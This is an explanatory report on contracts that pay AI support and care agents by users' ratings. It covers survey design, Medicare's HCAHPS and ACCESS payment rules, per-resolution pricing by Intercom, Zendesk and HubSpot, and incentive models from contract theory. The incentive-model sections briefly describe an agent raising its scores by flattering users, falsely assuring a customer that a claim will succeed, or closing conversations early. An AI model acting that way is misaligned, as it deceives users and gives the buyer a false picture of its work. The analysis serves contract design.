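# User-reported experience as an enforceable contractual target for AI agents

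## What does a contract that pays on users' ratings contain?

A contract that pays on users' ratings makes part of the fee for an AI agent depend on the scores that users give to the service or its result. An AI agent is software, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks with little supervision, such as answering a customer's question, changing a booking or issuing a refund. The provider is the firm that supplies the agent, the buyer (an airline or an insurer, for instance) pays for it, and the user deals with it, usually without signing anything. Paying on ratings is best established in health care, where insurers and governments have for years tied some of a hospital's or doctor's income to patients' answers on questionnaires.

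Buyers have reason to want such a clause because they cannot see most of what they pay for. The provider decides how much to spend on testing the agent, correcting the documents it draws on and tracing odd failures, and the buyer cannot observe these choices, a problem economists call hidden action. An AI agent does leave transcripts, but at three minutes each, 10,000 of them would take a person 500 hours to read. A second AI system could read them faster, but a transcript does not show whether a refund later arrived, or whether a user who typed "ok, thanks" then gave up. The user knows these things, but the user's rating also depends on much besides the provider's effort.

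### Satisfaction, experience, outcome and technical metric

People who write about "user experience" often run together four measures that respond to different things.

Users answer a satisfaction question by judging the service they received. The standard question in Zendesk, a widely used customer-support program, is "How would you rate the support you received?" According to Macha's *Zendesk CSAT explained*, the classic version offers only Good and Bad, while on the optional five-point scale, 4 and 5 count as good and everything else as bad. The share of good answers is the customer satisfaction score, or CSAT. As Airapetyan explains in *Customer Satisfaction question type*, a score of 85 usually means that 85% of the people who answered chose 4 or 5. Intercom's *Analyze and report on Fin AI Agent CSAT* uses the same calculation for an AI support agent called Fin, whose users choose between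 "terrible", "bad", "ok", "good" and "amazing". An "ok" therefore lowers the score as much as a "terrible" does, so a provider gains nothing by improving a user's rating from "terrible" to "ok".

An experience question asks what happened. HCAHPS, an American hospital survey, belongs to CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. One item in CMS's *Hospital Experience Survey* (2024) is "how often did nurses explain things in a way you could understand?", and the patient ticks Never, Sometimes, Usually or Always. This kind of questionnaire is called a patient-reported experience measure, or PREM. *What Is Patient Experience?*, from AHRQ, the US health-research agency that helped develop HCAHPS, distinguishes experience from satisfaction. Satisfaction depends on whether care met the patient's expectations, while experience concerns whether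 or how often something happened. Bull, Teede and colleagues (2022), in *Selecting and Implementing Patient-Reported Outcome and Experience Measures*, add that patients rating their satisfaction also consider what the service owed them and whether it was to blame. They also note that satisfaction surveys tend to use agree/disagree scales, on which some people agree with whatever they read.

Bull and colleagues call experience reports objective, which seems too strong. Deciding whether something was explained "in a way you could understand" takes some judgment, and HCAHPS also asks patients to rate the hospital from 0 to 10, which looks much like a satisfaction question. The distinction between experience and satisfaction still matters for payment. An agent that correctly refuses a refund may well get a 1 for satisfaction, but if the survey asks whether the agent explained the reason, the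 same annoyed user can honestly tick yes.

An outcome question asks about the user's own state rather than the service. The PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire, asks how often in the past two weeks problems such as "little interest or pleasure in doing things" have bothered the patient. According to *Factorial invariance of the Patient Health Questionnaire and Generalized Anxiety Disorder Questionnaire*, the four answers range from "Not at all" to "Nearly every day" and the total from 0 to 27, with higher scores for worse depression. AHRQ's *What Are Patient-Reported Measures?* names the PHQ-9 among the widely used patient-reported outcome measures (PROMs). Clinicians usually ask the questions before and after treatment and compare the scores. For a support agent, the nearest equivalent would be to ask the user a week later whether the problem has gone away.

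If a contract pays on outcomes, the provider has to be able to influence them. Roland and Dudley (2015), in *How Financial and Reputational Incentives Can Be Used to Improve Medical Care*, would not pay a family doctor on a quality-of-life questionnaire for patients with kidney disease, because too much of what it measures is beyond the doctor's influence. They find the same questionnaire relevant to a kidney specialist's practice. A questionnaire that works in the clinic also needs further testing before a contract can use it. CMS's *Patient-Reported Outcome Measures* (2022) requires this testing before a PROM can become the basis of a quality measure.

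Technical metrics, such as uptime, error rate, completed tasks and hospital readmissions, don't require asking users anything. They are cheap and can cover every conversation, but they can miss a poor user experience, a familiar complaint in computing contracts. The Australian law firm HopgoodGanim points out in *Contracting for end user experience* that a cloud service counts as "available" if its servers answer a ping, even when the application is too slow to use. TechTarget similarly describes IT departments that hit their targets while their users stay frustrated.

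### What the parties must put in writing

A contract that pays on users' ratings has to specify the question, who receives it and when, the baseline, the threshold, the adjustment, the payment rule, and who collects and audits the data. A promise that "users will be satisfied" is too vague to pay on. Medicare's Hospital Value-Based Purchasing programme, which moves money between hospitals according to their scores, specifies all of these terms. The table gives them for one measure, communication with nurses, in the payment year from October 2026 to September 2027. They come from CMS's *HCAHPS Fact Sheet* (2024), CMS's *HCAHPS and Hospital VBP* (2024), Quality Reporting Center's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Hospital Value-Based Purchasing (VBP) Program Quick Reference Guide* (2024) and MHA's *Medicare Quality Programs Reference Guide* (2026).

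| Term | Medicare's rule for communication with nurses |
|---|---|
| Question | How often nurses were courteous, listened carefully and explained things understandably; only "Always" counts |
| Who and when | A random sample of adult inpatients, 48 hours to 42 days after discharge, in every month of the year |
| Baseline | Scores from 2023, for comparison with 2025 |
| Threshold | 77.32%, the national median in 2023; the top standard is 86.30%, the average of the best tenth of hospitals; at least 100 completed surveys |
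| Adjustment | For the way the survey reached the patient (post, phone or web) and for the mix of patients |
| Payment rule | Points for the level reached or for improvement, whichever is larger; the survey carries 25% of a total score that redistributes 2% of base payments |
| Collection and audit | An approved survey firm, or the hospital itself with CMS's permission; CMS visits sites and checks records |

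The question has to stay the same for as long as payment depends on it. CMS revised the HCAHPS survey for patients discharged from January 2025, so its baseline came from the old questionnaire and its results from the new one. According to Quality Reporting Center, CMS therefore decided to score only the six measures the revision had not changed. It removed two others, staff responsiveness and care transition, from the payment formula. A software firm that redesigns its feedback form halfway through a contract creates the same problem on a smaller scale.

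The timing of a survey can matter more than its wording. A company using Fin, Intercom's AI agent, can send the survey when a customer replies with something like "Yes, that helped", when the customer goes quiet after an answer, or both. If it uses only the first setting, the survey reaches only people who have just said they are content. Intercom also explains how to skip the survey in conversations that the AI agent handled without human help, which are the ones a buyer of an AI agent would want to know about. There may be decent reasons for either setting in day-to-day use, but a contract that leaves the choice open has not really set a target.

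The minimum of 100 surveys limits the effect of chance. If the true share of good answers is 85%, the share in a random sample of 100 will commonly differ from it by as much as seven points. With 800 answers, the margin shrinks to about two and a half points.

Adjustment corrects scores for differences that the provider did not cause. CMS uses linear regression to estimate how much more or less favourably patients with particular characteristics tend to answer, regardless of hospital, and then adjusts scores in the opposite direction. Since January 2025, these characteristics have included whether the patient planned the stay in advance. A support agent's score needs a similar adjustment. If the buyer starts sending the agent billing disputes as well as forgotten passwords, its score will probably fall even though the agent has not changed.

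The payment rule involves two main choices. The first is the share at risk, meaning the part of the fee that depends on the target. Patients' answers determine only a quarter of 2%, or 0.5%, of a hospital's base payment from Medicare. The second is whether the payment rises gradually with the score, as Medicare's points do, or is paid in full once the score reaches a single threshold.

HopgoodGanim warns that either party holding the data would have an interest in the result, the provider in reports that show success and the customer in reports that show failure, since failure earns it a credit. The firm suggests considering a third party or a monitoring tool, and agreeing on the tool beforehand to avoid a "battle of the reports". CMS prescribes the whole procedure in a manual, now in version 19.0. Its *Introduction to HCAHPS Survey Training* (2026) lists an addendum to the manual covering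 patients discharged from July 2026. Few chatbot buyers will want such a manual, but they do need to settle who counts the ratings.

### Service levels, experience levels and enforcement

Technology contracts already have a standard form for technical metrics, the service-level agreement (SLA), which sets targets such as uptime or response time and a remedy for missing them. According to IEEE's *Service Level Agreements*, the most common remedy is a service credit, a discount on a later bill that grows with the size of the failure up to a cap; some agreements also let the customer leave after repeated failures.

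An experience-level agreement, or XLA, is most usefully defined as an agreement that sets targets for users' reported experience, but the trade uses the term loosely. WorldCC's *Experience Level Agreements (XLAs)* (2024), from an association of contract managers, lists satisfaction surveys as an XLA metric, but also application response times, error rates and login frequency, which can all be measured without asking users. The article recommends including a model for calculating credits or incentives. Acora's *The ultimate guide to SLAs, XLAs & Everything in Between* (2024), by a firm that sells IT services, says that an XLA has no thresholds and aims at 100% on everything, which gives a buyer no basis for withholding money. Everest Group, an analyst firm, complains that customers have removed the rewards and kept only the penalties, turning the XLA back into an ordinary SLA. The payment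 clause, not the label, therefore shows whether any money depends on users' answers.

An enforceable target needs a remedy and a measure that a party can prove to a court or an arbitrator. Both firms may know that the agent performed badly in March and still have no record that would prove it to an outsider. Morgan Lewis' *Experience Level Agreements Are on the Rise*, a note by a law firm, names subjectivity as the most obvious difficulty with XLAs. Subjectivity is less of an obstacle to proof than it sounds, because an arbitrator only has to decide how many users chose 4 or 5 and whether the survey went out as agreed, not whether users were right to be pleased. However, a high count does not prove that the service was good. The remedy can be a withheld payment, a credit, a bonus or a right to terminate, subject to legal limits such as the rule against penalties.

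### A running example

In a hypothetical contract, a support agent handles 10,000 conversations a month, each with a different user, for $1 per conversation. The buyer owes $8,000 of the $10,000 monthly fee regardless of the ratings, and the remaining $2,000 only if at least 85% of survey answers are 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first month, 800 users answer and 700 of them, or 87.5%, choose 4 or 5, so the buyer pays the full $10,000.

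If 21 of those 700 users had chosen a 3 instead, the score would have been 84.9% and the provider would have lost the whole $2,000. The parties have agreed on a question, a threshold and a payment rule, but not on who receives the survey, what the agent scored before, how to adjust for harder requests, or who keeps the data. The provider has earned its money under the terms as written, and later sections examine whether it should have.

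That depends on how easily the provider can game the score, how far selection distorts it, and what it adds to the technical metrics. Gaming the score means raising it without giving the buyer more of what it wants. Here 21 answers are worth $2,000, and a well-timed survey could supply them at almost no cost. Selection can distort the score through who uses the agent, who stays with it and who answers. In the example, 9,200 users didn't answer, so the share who would have given a 4 or 5 could be anywhere between 7% and 99%. The buyer can already see from its own logs which users came back within a week with the same problem. If the ratings only repeat what is in those logs, the buyer is paying $2,000 a month for information it already has.

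## Which contracts already pay for software or AI agents on users' reports?

Intercom, Zendesk and HubSpot, which sell customer-support software, charge for their AI agents by the resolved conversation. This outcome-based pricing comes close to paying on users' reports because it depends on whether the user's problem is solved, but the sellers judge that largely by what the agent did and whether the user came back. Since July 2026, Medicare has gone further by making up to half of what it pays for some technology-based treatment of depression and anxiety depend on patients' questionnaires. Germany has begun a similar change for health apps that doctors prescribe.

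### Payment per resolved conversation

Intercom charges $0.99 for each conversation that its agent Fin resolves. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom's help page on billing, defines a resolution as "confirmed" if the customer replies to Fin's last answer with something like "Ok thanks", and "assumed" if the customer leaves without asking for more help. Intercom charges the same for both. When a company runs Fin on another firm's helpdesk software, the wait before a resolution is assumed is 24 hours, according to Fin's price page.

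Intercom acknowledges that the buyer pays if a frustrated customer reads Fin's answer and leaves. It does not charge if Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to a human, if Fin has only returned a greeting, or if Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies. It also refunds the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. That refund may not cover a customer who gives up and phones instead, or who starts a new conversation.

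Intercom's rule on charging when a customer asks for a human needs to be clarified before a buyer signs. Sher writes that Intercom never charges when the customer explicitly asks for one. But according to a passage further down the same page, Intercom does charge if the buyer has set Fin to collect more information first and the customer then stops replying. The page for other helpdesks doesn't include this exception.

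Intercom also bills for outcomes that leave the user's problem unresolved. It charges $0.99 for a "procedure handoff", in which Fin follows the buyer's instructions and then transfers the user to a person, and $9.99 for matching a sales prospect to the buyer's criteria. These charges make sense for a buyer who wants those steps done, but they depend on whether Fin completes the task, regardless of the user's opinion.

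Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, a case study by the company that handles Intercom's billing, describes Intercom as charging only when a customer confirms that the answer worked. Under its current terms, Intercom also charges when a customer reads an answer and leaves without asking for more help. Suppose that in the running example 1,500 of the 10,000 users confirm, 5,000 read an answer and leave, and 3,500 ask for more help. At $0.99 per charge, the buyer would owe $6,435 under the current terms and $1,485 if only confirmations counted.

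An assumed resolution is a technical metric, because Intercom can record it without asking the user anything. Intercom does have a fair reason to count a user's silence as a resolution. People whose problem is solved rarely stay to say so, and a provider paid only for confirmed resolutions would do a lot of useful work without being paid.

Under Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, a messaging conversation counts as an automated resolution only if it has been inactive for 72 hours, an AI evaluation has confirmed that the agent's response was relevant, and the last interaction was of a listed kind, such as positive feedback from the user. For email and web forms, Robylon (2026), a software vendor, reports that either positive feedback or no feedback counts, provided that no human agent replied and a separate language model approved the transcript. BriefGlance's *Zendesk Bets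 on AI Workforce with New Pay-for-Resolution Model* puts the starting price at around $1.50.

Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* separates "verified" resolutions from "contained" ones, and Zendesk bills only for the verified ones. The automated resolution rate it shows customers now includes both, so the rate may rise without any change in the agent or the bill. A contract target set on that rate before the change would now be easier to meet.

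*Zendesk Relate 2026 Showed Why Agentic Customer Service Starts With Knowledge*, by the analyst firm Forrester, approves of charging for verified resolutions because this aligns the price with business outcomes. The verification protects buyers from paying for nonsense, but it checks for relevance, and a relevant answer may leave the problem unsolved. Zendesk also runs the check itself, so the seller decides which of its own conversations to bill.

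HubSpot switched its Customer Agent to outcome-based pricing on 14 April 2026, at $0.50 per resolved conversation. The old price was $1.00 per conversation, according to *HubSpot Breeze Pricing Change* (2026), a blog post by another vendor, Resolve247. HubSpot argues that most AI tools aren't priced this way because they can't promise consistent results, whereas its own agent can draw on the customer data already in HubSpot.

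Commentators disagree about how demanding HubSpot's test is. In a guide to the product, OnTheFuze calls the definition strict because the agent must at least share a content source or complete an action the buyer has set up, and because HubSpot charges nothing when the agent hands over to a human. Resolve247 calls it broad and warns that more conversations are billable than buyers may expect, although it thinks most bills will fall by about two-thirds. Both may be right, since a precise condition can still be easy to meet. Sending a link to a help article, for example, is only weak evidence that the agent helped.

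Payment per resolution protects the buyer when a user complains in the conversation, but much less when the user gets a bad answer and doesn't complain. A clause that tied payment to ratings could cover some of those cases, but only if the users who didn't complain answer the survey. Intercom's standard price does not depend on its satisfaction survey, so a buyer who wants the ratings to affect the bill has to negotiate that separately.

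### Experience targets in outsourcing contracts

Outsourcing contracts, under which a supplier runs a company's IT support or call centre for several years, can also tie payment to users' ratings. The parties can add an experience-level agreement (XLA) as a report that doesn't affect payment, and discuss the scores at their regular meetings. They can offer a bonus for good scores on top of the ordinary service levels, which costs the buyer extra. Or they can shift to ratings some of the money that already depends on uptime and response times, which gives the supplier less reason to answer the phone quickly.

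A target fixed for the whole term is hard to get right. When the parties sign, they may have no reliable score from the previous supplier, or only one based on a different survey question. The buyer may later replace everyone's laptops or impose a new login procedure, which will lower the ratings through no fault of the supplier. Users also get used to better service and then rate the same service lower.

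The parties can instead measure for six months or a year without tying payment to the results, set the first target from what they find, and review it annually. But a supplier that expects good results to raise the next year's target has less reason to perform very well, and a yearly review without a fallback rule gives the parties no set way to resolve a disagreement over the new target.

### What Medicare's ACCESS model pays for

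Medicare's ACCESS model (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions) started on 5 July 2026 and will run for ten years. It pays organisations a flat annual amount to manage a patient's chronic condition, but pays in full only if enough patients improve. Patients join voluntarily. *New Medicare ACCESS model aims to reward results, not volume* (Payerchin, 2026) describes four tracks. Two cover heart, kidney and metabolic conditions and measure results mainly by blood pressure, weight and laboratory tests. The other two cover behavioural health (depression and anxiety) and chronic pain in muscles and joints, and measure results by what patients report.

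The behavioural health track pays $180 for a patient's first year, according to CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets*. Medicare covers 80%, or $144, and the patient owes the other $36, which the organisation may waive if it does so for everyone. CMS pays $12, a twelfth of Medicare's share, for each valid monthly claim until it has paid $72, which takes six months if the organisation claims every month. CMS withholds the remaining $72 until the year is over and the results are available. All these amounts are halved for a follow-on year.

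Patients' answers can affect 50% of Medicare's payment here, compared with 0.5% of base payments in the hospital programme described in the previous section.

Each patient fills in two questionnaires, the PHQ-9 for depression and the seven-item GAD-7 for anxiety. To enter the first-year tier, a patient needs a score of at least 10 on either one. A score that starts at 10 or more must improve by at least 5 points on the PHQ-9 and by at least 4 on the GAD-7. A score that starts below 10 must end below 10.

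CMS gives no credit for meeting only one of the two targets. A patient whose PHQ-9 score falls from 16 to 9 but whose GAD-7 score rises from 8 to 10 counts as a failure, even though the depression has eased a good deal. Another patient, with low anxiety throughout, counts as a success after going from 20 to 15 on the PHQ-9, which is still well above the minimum score for entry. CMS describes the required improvement as the smallest change that matters clinically, not as the goal of treatment.

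The third required measure is the Patient Global Impression of Change, a single question on how the patient has changed since treatment began, with seven answers from "very much improved" to "very much worse". CMS requires an answer but sets no target for it. A patient who answers "very much worse" can still count as a success if the other two scores are good enough, but a patient with no answer counts as a failure. The organisation therefore has a reason to collect the rating but no direct financial reason to inflate it.

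CMS wants to use these answers to check its targets. According to CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications*, which sets out the terms for joining, it will compare patients' overall judgments with the changes in their questionnaire scores. If many patients whose PHQ-9 score fell by 5 points report no improvement, the target is probably too low. A buyer of an AI agent could cheaply do the same by collecting a rating for a year before tying payment to it.

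The pain track works similarly. For example, a patient with lower back pain must improve by 8 points out of 100 on a disability questionnaire. Each patient also rates their pain intensity from 0 to 10, and the result still counts if that rating rises by up to 2 points. CMS is paying mainly for patients to be able to do more, even if they hurt about as much as before.

### How ACCESS turns scores into money

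An organisation earns full payment if at least 50% of its patients complete the year and meet every required target. Patients who drop out of contact or choose to leave count as failures. CMS excludes only patients who move out of the organisation's service area or lose eligibility. If 30 of 100 patients drop out of contact, at least 50 of the remaining 70, or 71%, must succeed.

This rule penalises missing answers much more heavily than the usual satisfaction score does. If the parties in the running example counted everyone who failed to answer as dissatisfied, the score would drop from 87.5% to 7%, and no support agent could reach 85% on that basis. ACCESS can use the rule because its threshold is only 50% and the organisation works with each patient for a year, which gives it time to get the answers.

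Under the request for applications, if the share of patients who succeeded is below the threshold, CMS divides that share by 50% and pays the resulting fraction of the full amount, but never less than half. An organisation in the behavioural health track that has made all its monthly claims would receive the following amounts from Medicare.

| Patients who meet every target | Total per patient | Part of the withheld $72 that CMS releases |
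|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | $144.00 | $72.00 |
| 40% | $115.20 | $43.20 |
| 30% | $86.40 | $14.40 |
| 25% or less | $72.00 | $0 |

The incentive is strong in the middle of this range and disappears at both ends. With 100 patients and a success rate between 25% and 50%, each additional success earns an organisation $288, twice what Medicare pays for a patient's whole year. An additional success earns nothing if the rate is already above 50%, or if it only lifts the rate from 10% to 11%. CMS has other ways to put pressure on organisations at both ends. It may remove those that fall short, and its *ACCESS for Primary Care Providers and Referring Clinicians* announces that from winter 2028 CMS will publish each organisation's results, adjusted for differences between patients.

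The 50% threshold applies to everyone through 2027. It should rise after that, since CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* describes a minimum that increases with each year of participation.

A separate rule discourages organisations from taking the money and leaving treatment to other providers. An organisation's payment is cut unless at least 90% of its patients go the year without another Medicare provider starting certain substitute services, such as a new psychiatric evaluation. The request for applications caps this cut at 25% and applies only the larger of the two cuts, so that an organisation is not penalised twice for the same year.

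The organisation whose income depends on the questionnaires also collects them. It may even choose the moment to some extent, because in this track it can submit final scores up to 180 days before the year ends, and a later relapse does not cancel the success. CMS tries to contain the conflict of interest with detailed rules:

- Organisations may not alter the wording, the order or the answer options of a questionnaire.
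- An online form may not show an answer already selected, and it must let patients go back.
- CMS will ask for screenshots of what patients see.
- Organisations must keep a record of the source, date and method of collection for every score.
- CMS can audit organisations at random or because their data look odd, and can withhold or recover the money if they cannot substantiate the scores.

These rules are a useful but limited model for a software contract. An auditor can establish that a patient ticked a box on a given day, but will find it harder to learn whether a friendly coach had just explained how much depended on the answer.

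CMS will also run a randomised test. In the first year, one in ten people who try to join will go into a comparison group, which keeps ordinary Medicare care but cannot use the ACCESS track for 12 months. Comparing the groups should show whether ACCESS as a whole improves health or saves money. It cannot isolate the effect of paying providers based on questionnaires, because ACCESS patients also get a different kind of care. The first patients will complete their first year in July 2027 at the earliest.

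### Who joined ACCESS, and what AI agents do there

Payerchin reports that CMS had accepted 160 organisations for the launch. They include Withings, which makes connected devices, and Doctronic, which Fierce Healthcare's *A deeper dive into the ACCESS Model* calls an AI doctor startup. DistilINFO reports that Jimini Health, an AI-backed mental health company, is also in the first group.

ACCESS does not require AI, but its request for applications allows clinicians to use AI tools and allows software to deliver treatment directly under a clinician's oversight. In either case, a named physician must take responsibility for care. Medicare contracts with the organisation, so it pays the same whether a therapist or a program delivers the treatment. A Food and Drug Administration pilot lets some digital devices reach ACCESS patients without the authorisation they would normally need. CMS requires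 patients who receive these devices to give enhanced consent.

The price still pushes organisations towards software. The full $180 is $15 a month, enough for 15 minutes of a clinician's time at $60 an hour. Neil Batlivala, who runs the participating company Pair Team, told Fierce Healthcare that rates have to be low to encourage the use of AI. Aneesh Chopra, a former US chief technology officer, expects AI agents to reach nearly every patient with uncontrolled high blood pressure, whereas human staff could attend only to those at highest risk.

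Several experienced companies, including Omada Health and Hinge Health, did not apply. Omada's president said the payments would not cover the cost of good care. In Becker's Behavioral Health's *'The economics just don't work'*, Anh Kremer of the provider Sagent Behavioral Health said much the same about the behavioural health track. Ashul Govil, medical director at the digital care company Story Health, worries about the companies that did join. He says most of them have never delivered care or shown real results for patients.

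All these people have a commercial interest in the rates, and they disagree mainly about the rates. Omada's president endorses paying for outcomes. So the criticism gives little reason to think that patients' questionnaires are the wrong basis for payment. It does suggest that a provider will want a higher price when half of it is uncertain, and a buyer of AI agents should expect the same.

The government is expanding ACCESS before any results are in. From 1 April 2027, the model will also cover heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, substance use disorders and tobacco cessation. This doubles the number of tracks to eight, according to *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* (Vaidya, 2026). CMS will also add a follow-on period for chronic pain. Insurers that cover 165 million Americans have pledged to adopt similar payment methods.

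In November 2026 CMS published a roadmap for AI in health care that proposes outcome-based payment for AI-enabled chronic care, prevention, screening and lifestyle coaching. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* that ACCESS would be one way to make these payments, and that the administration wants to extend it to primary care. Bettelheim also warns that under the present system Medicare may keep paying rates based on doctors' labour for services that need much less of it. Payment by outcome avoids that problem because the price doesn't depend on who or what did the work.

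### Prescribed health apps in Germany

Doctors and psychotherapists in Germany can prescribe approved health apps. Statutory health insurers pay the software companies that provide them, and German law now requires part of the price to depend on performance. This arrangement makes the apps relevant here, although many are not AI agents. A typical one might take a patient with insomnia or depression through a fixed course of exercises.

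From 2026 that part must be at least 20%. The performance data include how patients use the app and how satisfied they are, which they rate on a scale from 0 to 10. The manufacturer must word its request for answers neutrally and leave patients free to ignore it, and it may send only one reminder. As a result, many patients may not reply.

The first usage data are due in April 2027 and the first satisfaction data in April 2028, more than two years after the 20% rule took effect. Until then, manufacturers and insurers cannot base a price agreement on the official satisfaction scores, and the ordinary procedure continues. A manufacturer sets its own price for the first year, then negotiates with the national association of insurers, and an arbitration board decides if they cannot agree.

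Manufacturers object that the scores will be biased and expensive to collect. The objection about bias is serious, because patients who found an app useless may have deleted it long before the survey arrives, and an app for severe depression may get lower scores than one for mild back pain regardless of its quality. The cost is hardest on small companies, which have to build the same survey system as large ones for far fewer patients. Insurers argue that they have paid high prices for apps whose benefit was often uncertain, and that a manufacturer should earn less if patients stop using its app or get nothing from it. Usage data can show that patients have abandoned an app, but insurers need patients' own reports to find out whether those who keep opening it feel any better.

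## When should a rating count in the payment formula at all?

Bengt Holmström proved in *Moral hazard and observability* (1979) that an extra measure, such as patients' reports alongside an app's usage data, should affect payment if, and only if, it contains information about the provider's effort that the other measures lack. If a rating meets this condition, its weight depends on how noisy it is and on whether the provider can raise it without helping anyone.

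### The informativeness principle

In Holmström's model, the buyer sees only a result, which depends on the provider's hidden action and on luck. Tying pay to the result motivates the provider but also exposes it to luck, so a provider that dislikes risk will want a higher average fee. A second signal is useful if it helps the buyer infer the action, because the buyer can then create the same incentive while exposing the provider to less luck.

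Here x is the result, y is the extra signal and a is the action. The signal is worthless if the probability of seeing x and y together can be written as g(x, y) × h(x, a). Only h depends on the action, and h does not contain y, so a buyer who knows x learns nothing more about the action from y. If the probability can't be written this way, the signal has some value however noisy it is, provided that collecting and using it costs nothing.

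If a survey asks only whether a refund arrived, and the buyer's payment system already records every refund, the answers add only users' mistakes and should have zero weight. Few logs can show whether the agent's explanation made sense to the user, so even a noisy answer to that question should have some weight.

A signal can also be useful without measuring effort. Holmström's example is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs. If the machine stops because of a part he does not maintain, he should be paid more than if one of his own parts failed. A survey could similarly ask whether the agent or the airline's refund policy disappointed the user.

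Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb report that economists regard this principle as perhaps the most robust result about hidden action. It can fail when a mathematical shortcut in the original proof is invalid, but *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* shows that these failures require an exact coincidence among the parameters. Two limits that Holmström mentions matter more in practice. If the provider doesn't mind risk, the contract needs no extra signal, because the buyer can make the provider bear the full consequences of the result. And if the parties consider only simple contracts, such as straight-line formulas or steps like the single threshold in the running example, an informative signal may not improve the best one.

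### How much weight should a noisy rating get?

Linear formulas, which pay a constant amount per unit of measured performance, are easier to analyse than steps and have practical advantages. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) explains that theoretically optimal contracts can be opaque and brittle, while linear ones are optimal against the worst case when the buyer is unsure of the details.

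Suppose effort *e* is worth *e* to the buyer and costs the provider *e*²/2. If the buyer could see effort, the parties would agree on *e* = 1, which leaves a surplus of 1 − ½ = ½ to share. The buyer instead sees a rating, equal to *e* plus noise with variance *A*, and a technical metric, equal to *e* plus separate noise with variance *B*. It pays a fixed fee plus *a* times the rating plus *b* times the metric.

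Each extra unit of effort raises the provider's expected pay by a + b, so the provider chooses e = a + b. In the usual version of this model, fluctuating pay costs the provider (r/2)(a²A + b²B), where r is its aversion to risk. The fixed fee only moves money between the parties, so the surplus is:

(a + b) − (a + b)²/2 − (r/2)(a²A + b²B)

At the best weights, a small change in a or b makes no difference to the surplus. That gives two equations, 1 − (a + b) = raA and 1 − (a + b) = rbB. Their solution for the rating's weight is:

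a = (1/A) / (1/A + 1/B + r)

The metric's weight b has the same denominator, with 1/B as the numerator. Statisticians call 1/A the precision of the rating and 1/B the precision of the metric, so each measure's weight is proportional to its precision.

Let the rating's variance be 4, the metric's variance 1, and r = 1. The precisions are 0.25 and 1, the denominator is 2.25, and the weights are 0.11 for the rating and 0.44 for the metric. The provider gets 11 cents for each extra dollar of value that the rating indicates. The surplus is 0.278, compared with 0.25 if the buyer pays on the metric alone. The rating adds only 11% to the surplus, so it should count unless the survey costs more than that gain.

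Sending more surveys reduces the variance that comes from who happened to answer, but not the variance from things that affect everybody, such as a month of cancelled flights. If 800 answers leave a variance of 0.5 from who answered and 3.5 from shared causes, an unlimited number of answers would raise the rating's weight only from 0.11 to 0.125.

The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If the same cancelled flights depress both the rating and the metric, the rating is less useful. With these variances, the rating's weight falls to zero when the correlation between the errors reaches 0.5. Above that it becomes negative, because the rating is then mainly useful for estimating how much bad luck affected the metric. The measured correlations reported in a later section are between the scores themselves, not between their errors. Good work raises both scores,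 so even a high correlation between them would not prove that the rating is redundant.

This argument for ratings is rather weak for a large provider. Good and bad luck mostly cancel out across thousands of customers, so the firm's r for any one contract is close to zero. At r = 0, the buyer can put a weight of 1 on the metric, ignore the rating and reach the full surplus of ½. Ratings therefore belong in a contract with such a firm only if the technical metric measures the wrong thing.

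### When the provider can please instead of help

So far the provider has had only one kind of effort to choose. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes how his work moved from narrow pay-for-performance models to models of employees with several tasks. The model below simplifies those that he and Paul Milgrom, and separately George Baker, developed in the early 1990s.

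The provider can both help the user (h) and please the user (p), at costs of h²/2 and p²/2. Helping means fixing the booking, and pleasing means complimenting users or telling them what they hope to hear. The buyer values only h. The rating is h + kp, where k is the effect of a unit of pleasing on the rating compared with a unit of help. The model leaves out noise and risk.

If the buyer pays an amount a per unit of rating, the provider chooses h = a and p = ak. The surplus is then a − a²/2 − a²k²/2, which is largest at a = 1/(1 + k²). At that weight the surplus is ½ × 1/(1 + k²), so the best weight is also the fraction of the ideal surplus that the parties can reach.

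| k | Best weight on the rating | Help | Pleasing | Share of the ideal surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 20% |

At k = 2, the provider spends four times as much on pleasing as on helping, even when the buyer chooses the best possible weight. A buyer who overlooked the problem and set the weight at 1 would do much worse. The surplus would be zero at k = 1 and −1.5 at k = 2, a loss three times the size of the ideal surplus.

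Pleasing may also do damage. An insurer's agent might assure a customer that a claim will succeed when it won't, and the insurer then faces a dispute. If each unit of pleasing costs the buyer d, the surplus becomes a(1 − dk) − a²(1 + k²)/2, and the best weight is:

a = (1 − dk) / (1 + k²)

With k = 1 and d = 0.5, the weight is 0.25, and the parties reach only an eighth of the ideal surplus. With k = 2 and the same d, dk = 1 and the weight is zero. When dk exceeds 1, the formula gives a negative weight, but paying less for better ratings would only discourage help, so the buyer should leave the rating out. How easily AI systems learn to please directly affects k, and a later section discusses it.

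If we add back noise of variance A and risk aversion r, the denominator becomes 1 + k² + rA. More surveys reduce A but don't change k or d. A buyer can roughly estimate k by having the agent write more warmly in a random half of conversations, without changing what it does for users, and measuring how much the ratings rise. Estimating d is harder because the damage may appear months later, in complaints or cancelled policies.

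Providers can game technical metrics too. A provider paid for each closed conversation can close conversations early. Let the metric be h + jg, where g is this kind of gaming, also at a cost of g²/2. If the buyer pays on both measures, the algebra is the same as in the noise example, with k² and j² in place of the two variances and 1 in place of r. With k = j = 1, each measure gets a weight of one third and the parties reach two thirds of the ideal surplus, compared with half if they use either measure alone. Splitting the incentive across both measures helps because each kind of gaming raises only one of them, while real help raises both.

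This is a better reason than noise to include ratings in a contract with a large provider, because it applies even if the provider isn't risk-averse. But it holds only if gaming each measure takes a different trick. If premature closing also raises ratings, perhaps because the survey reaches users before they discover the problem, ratings add less protection.

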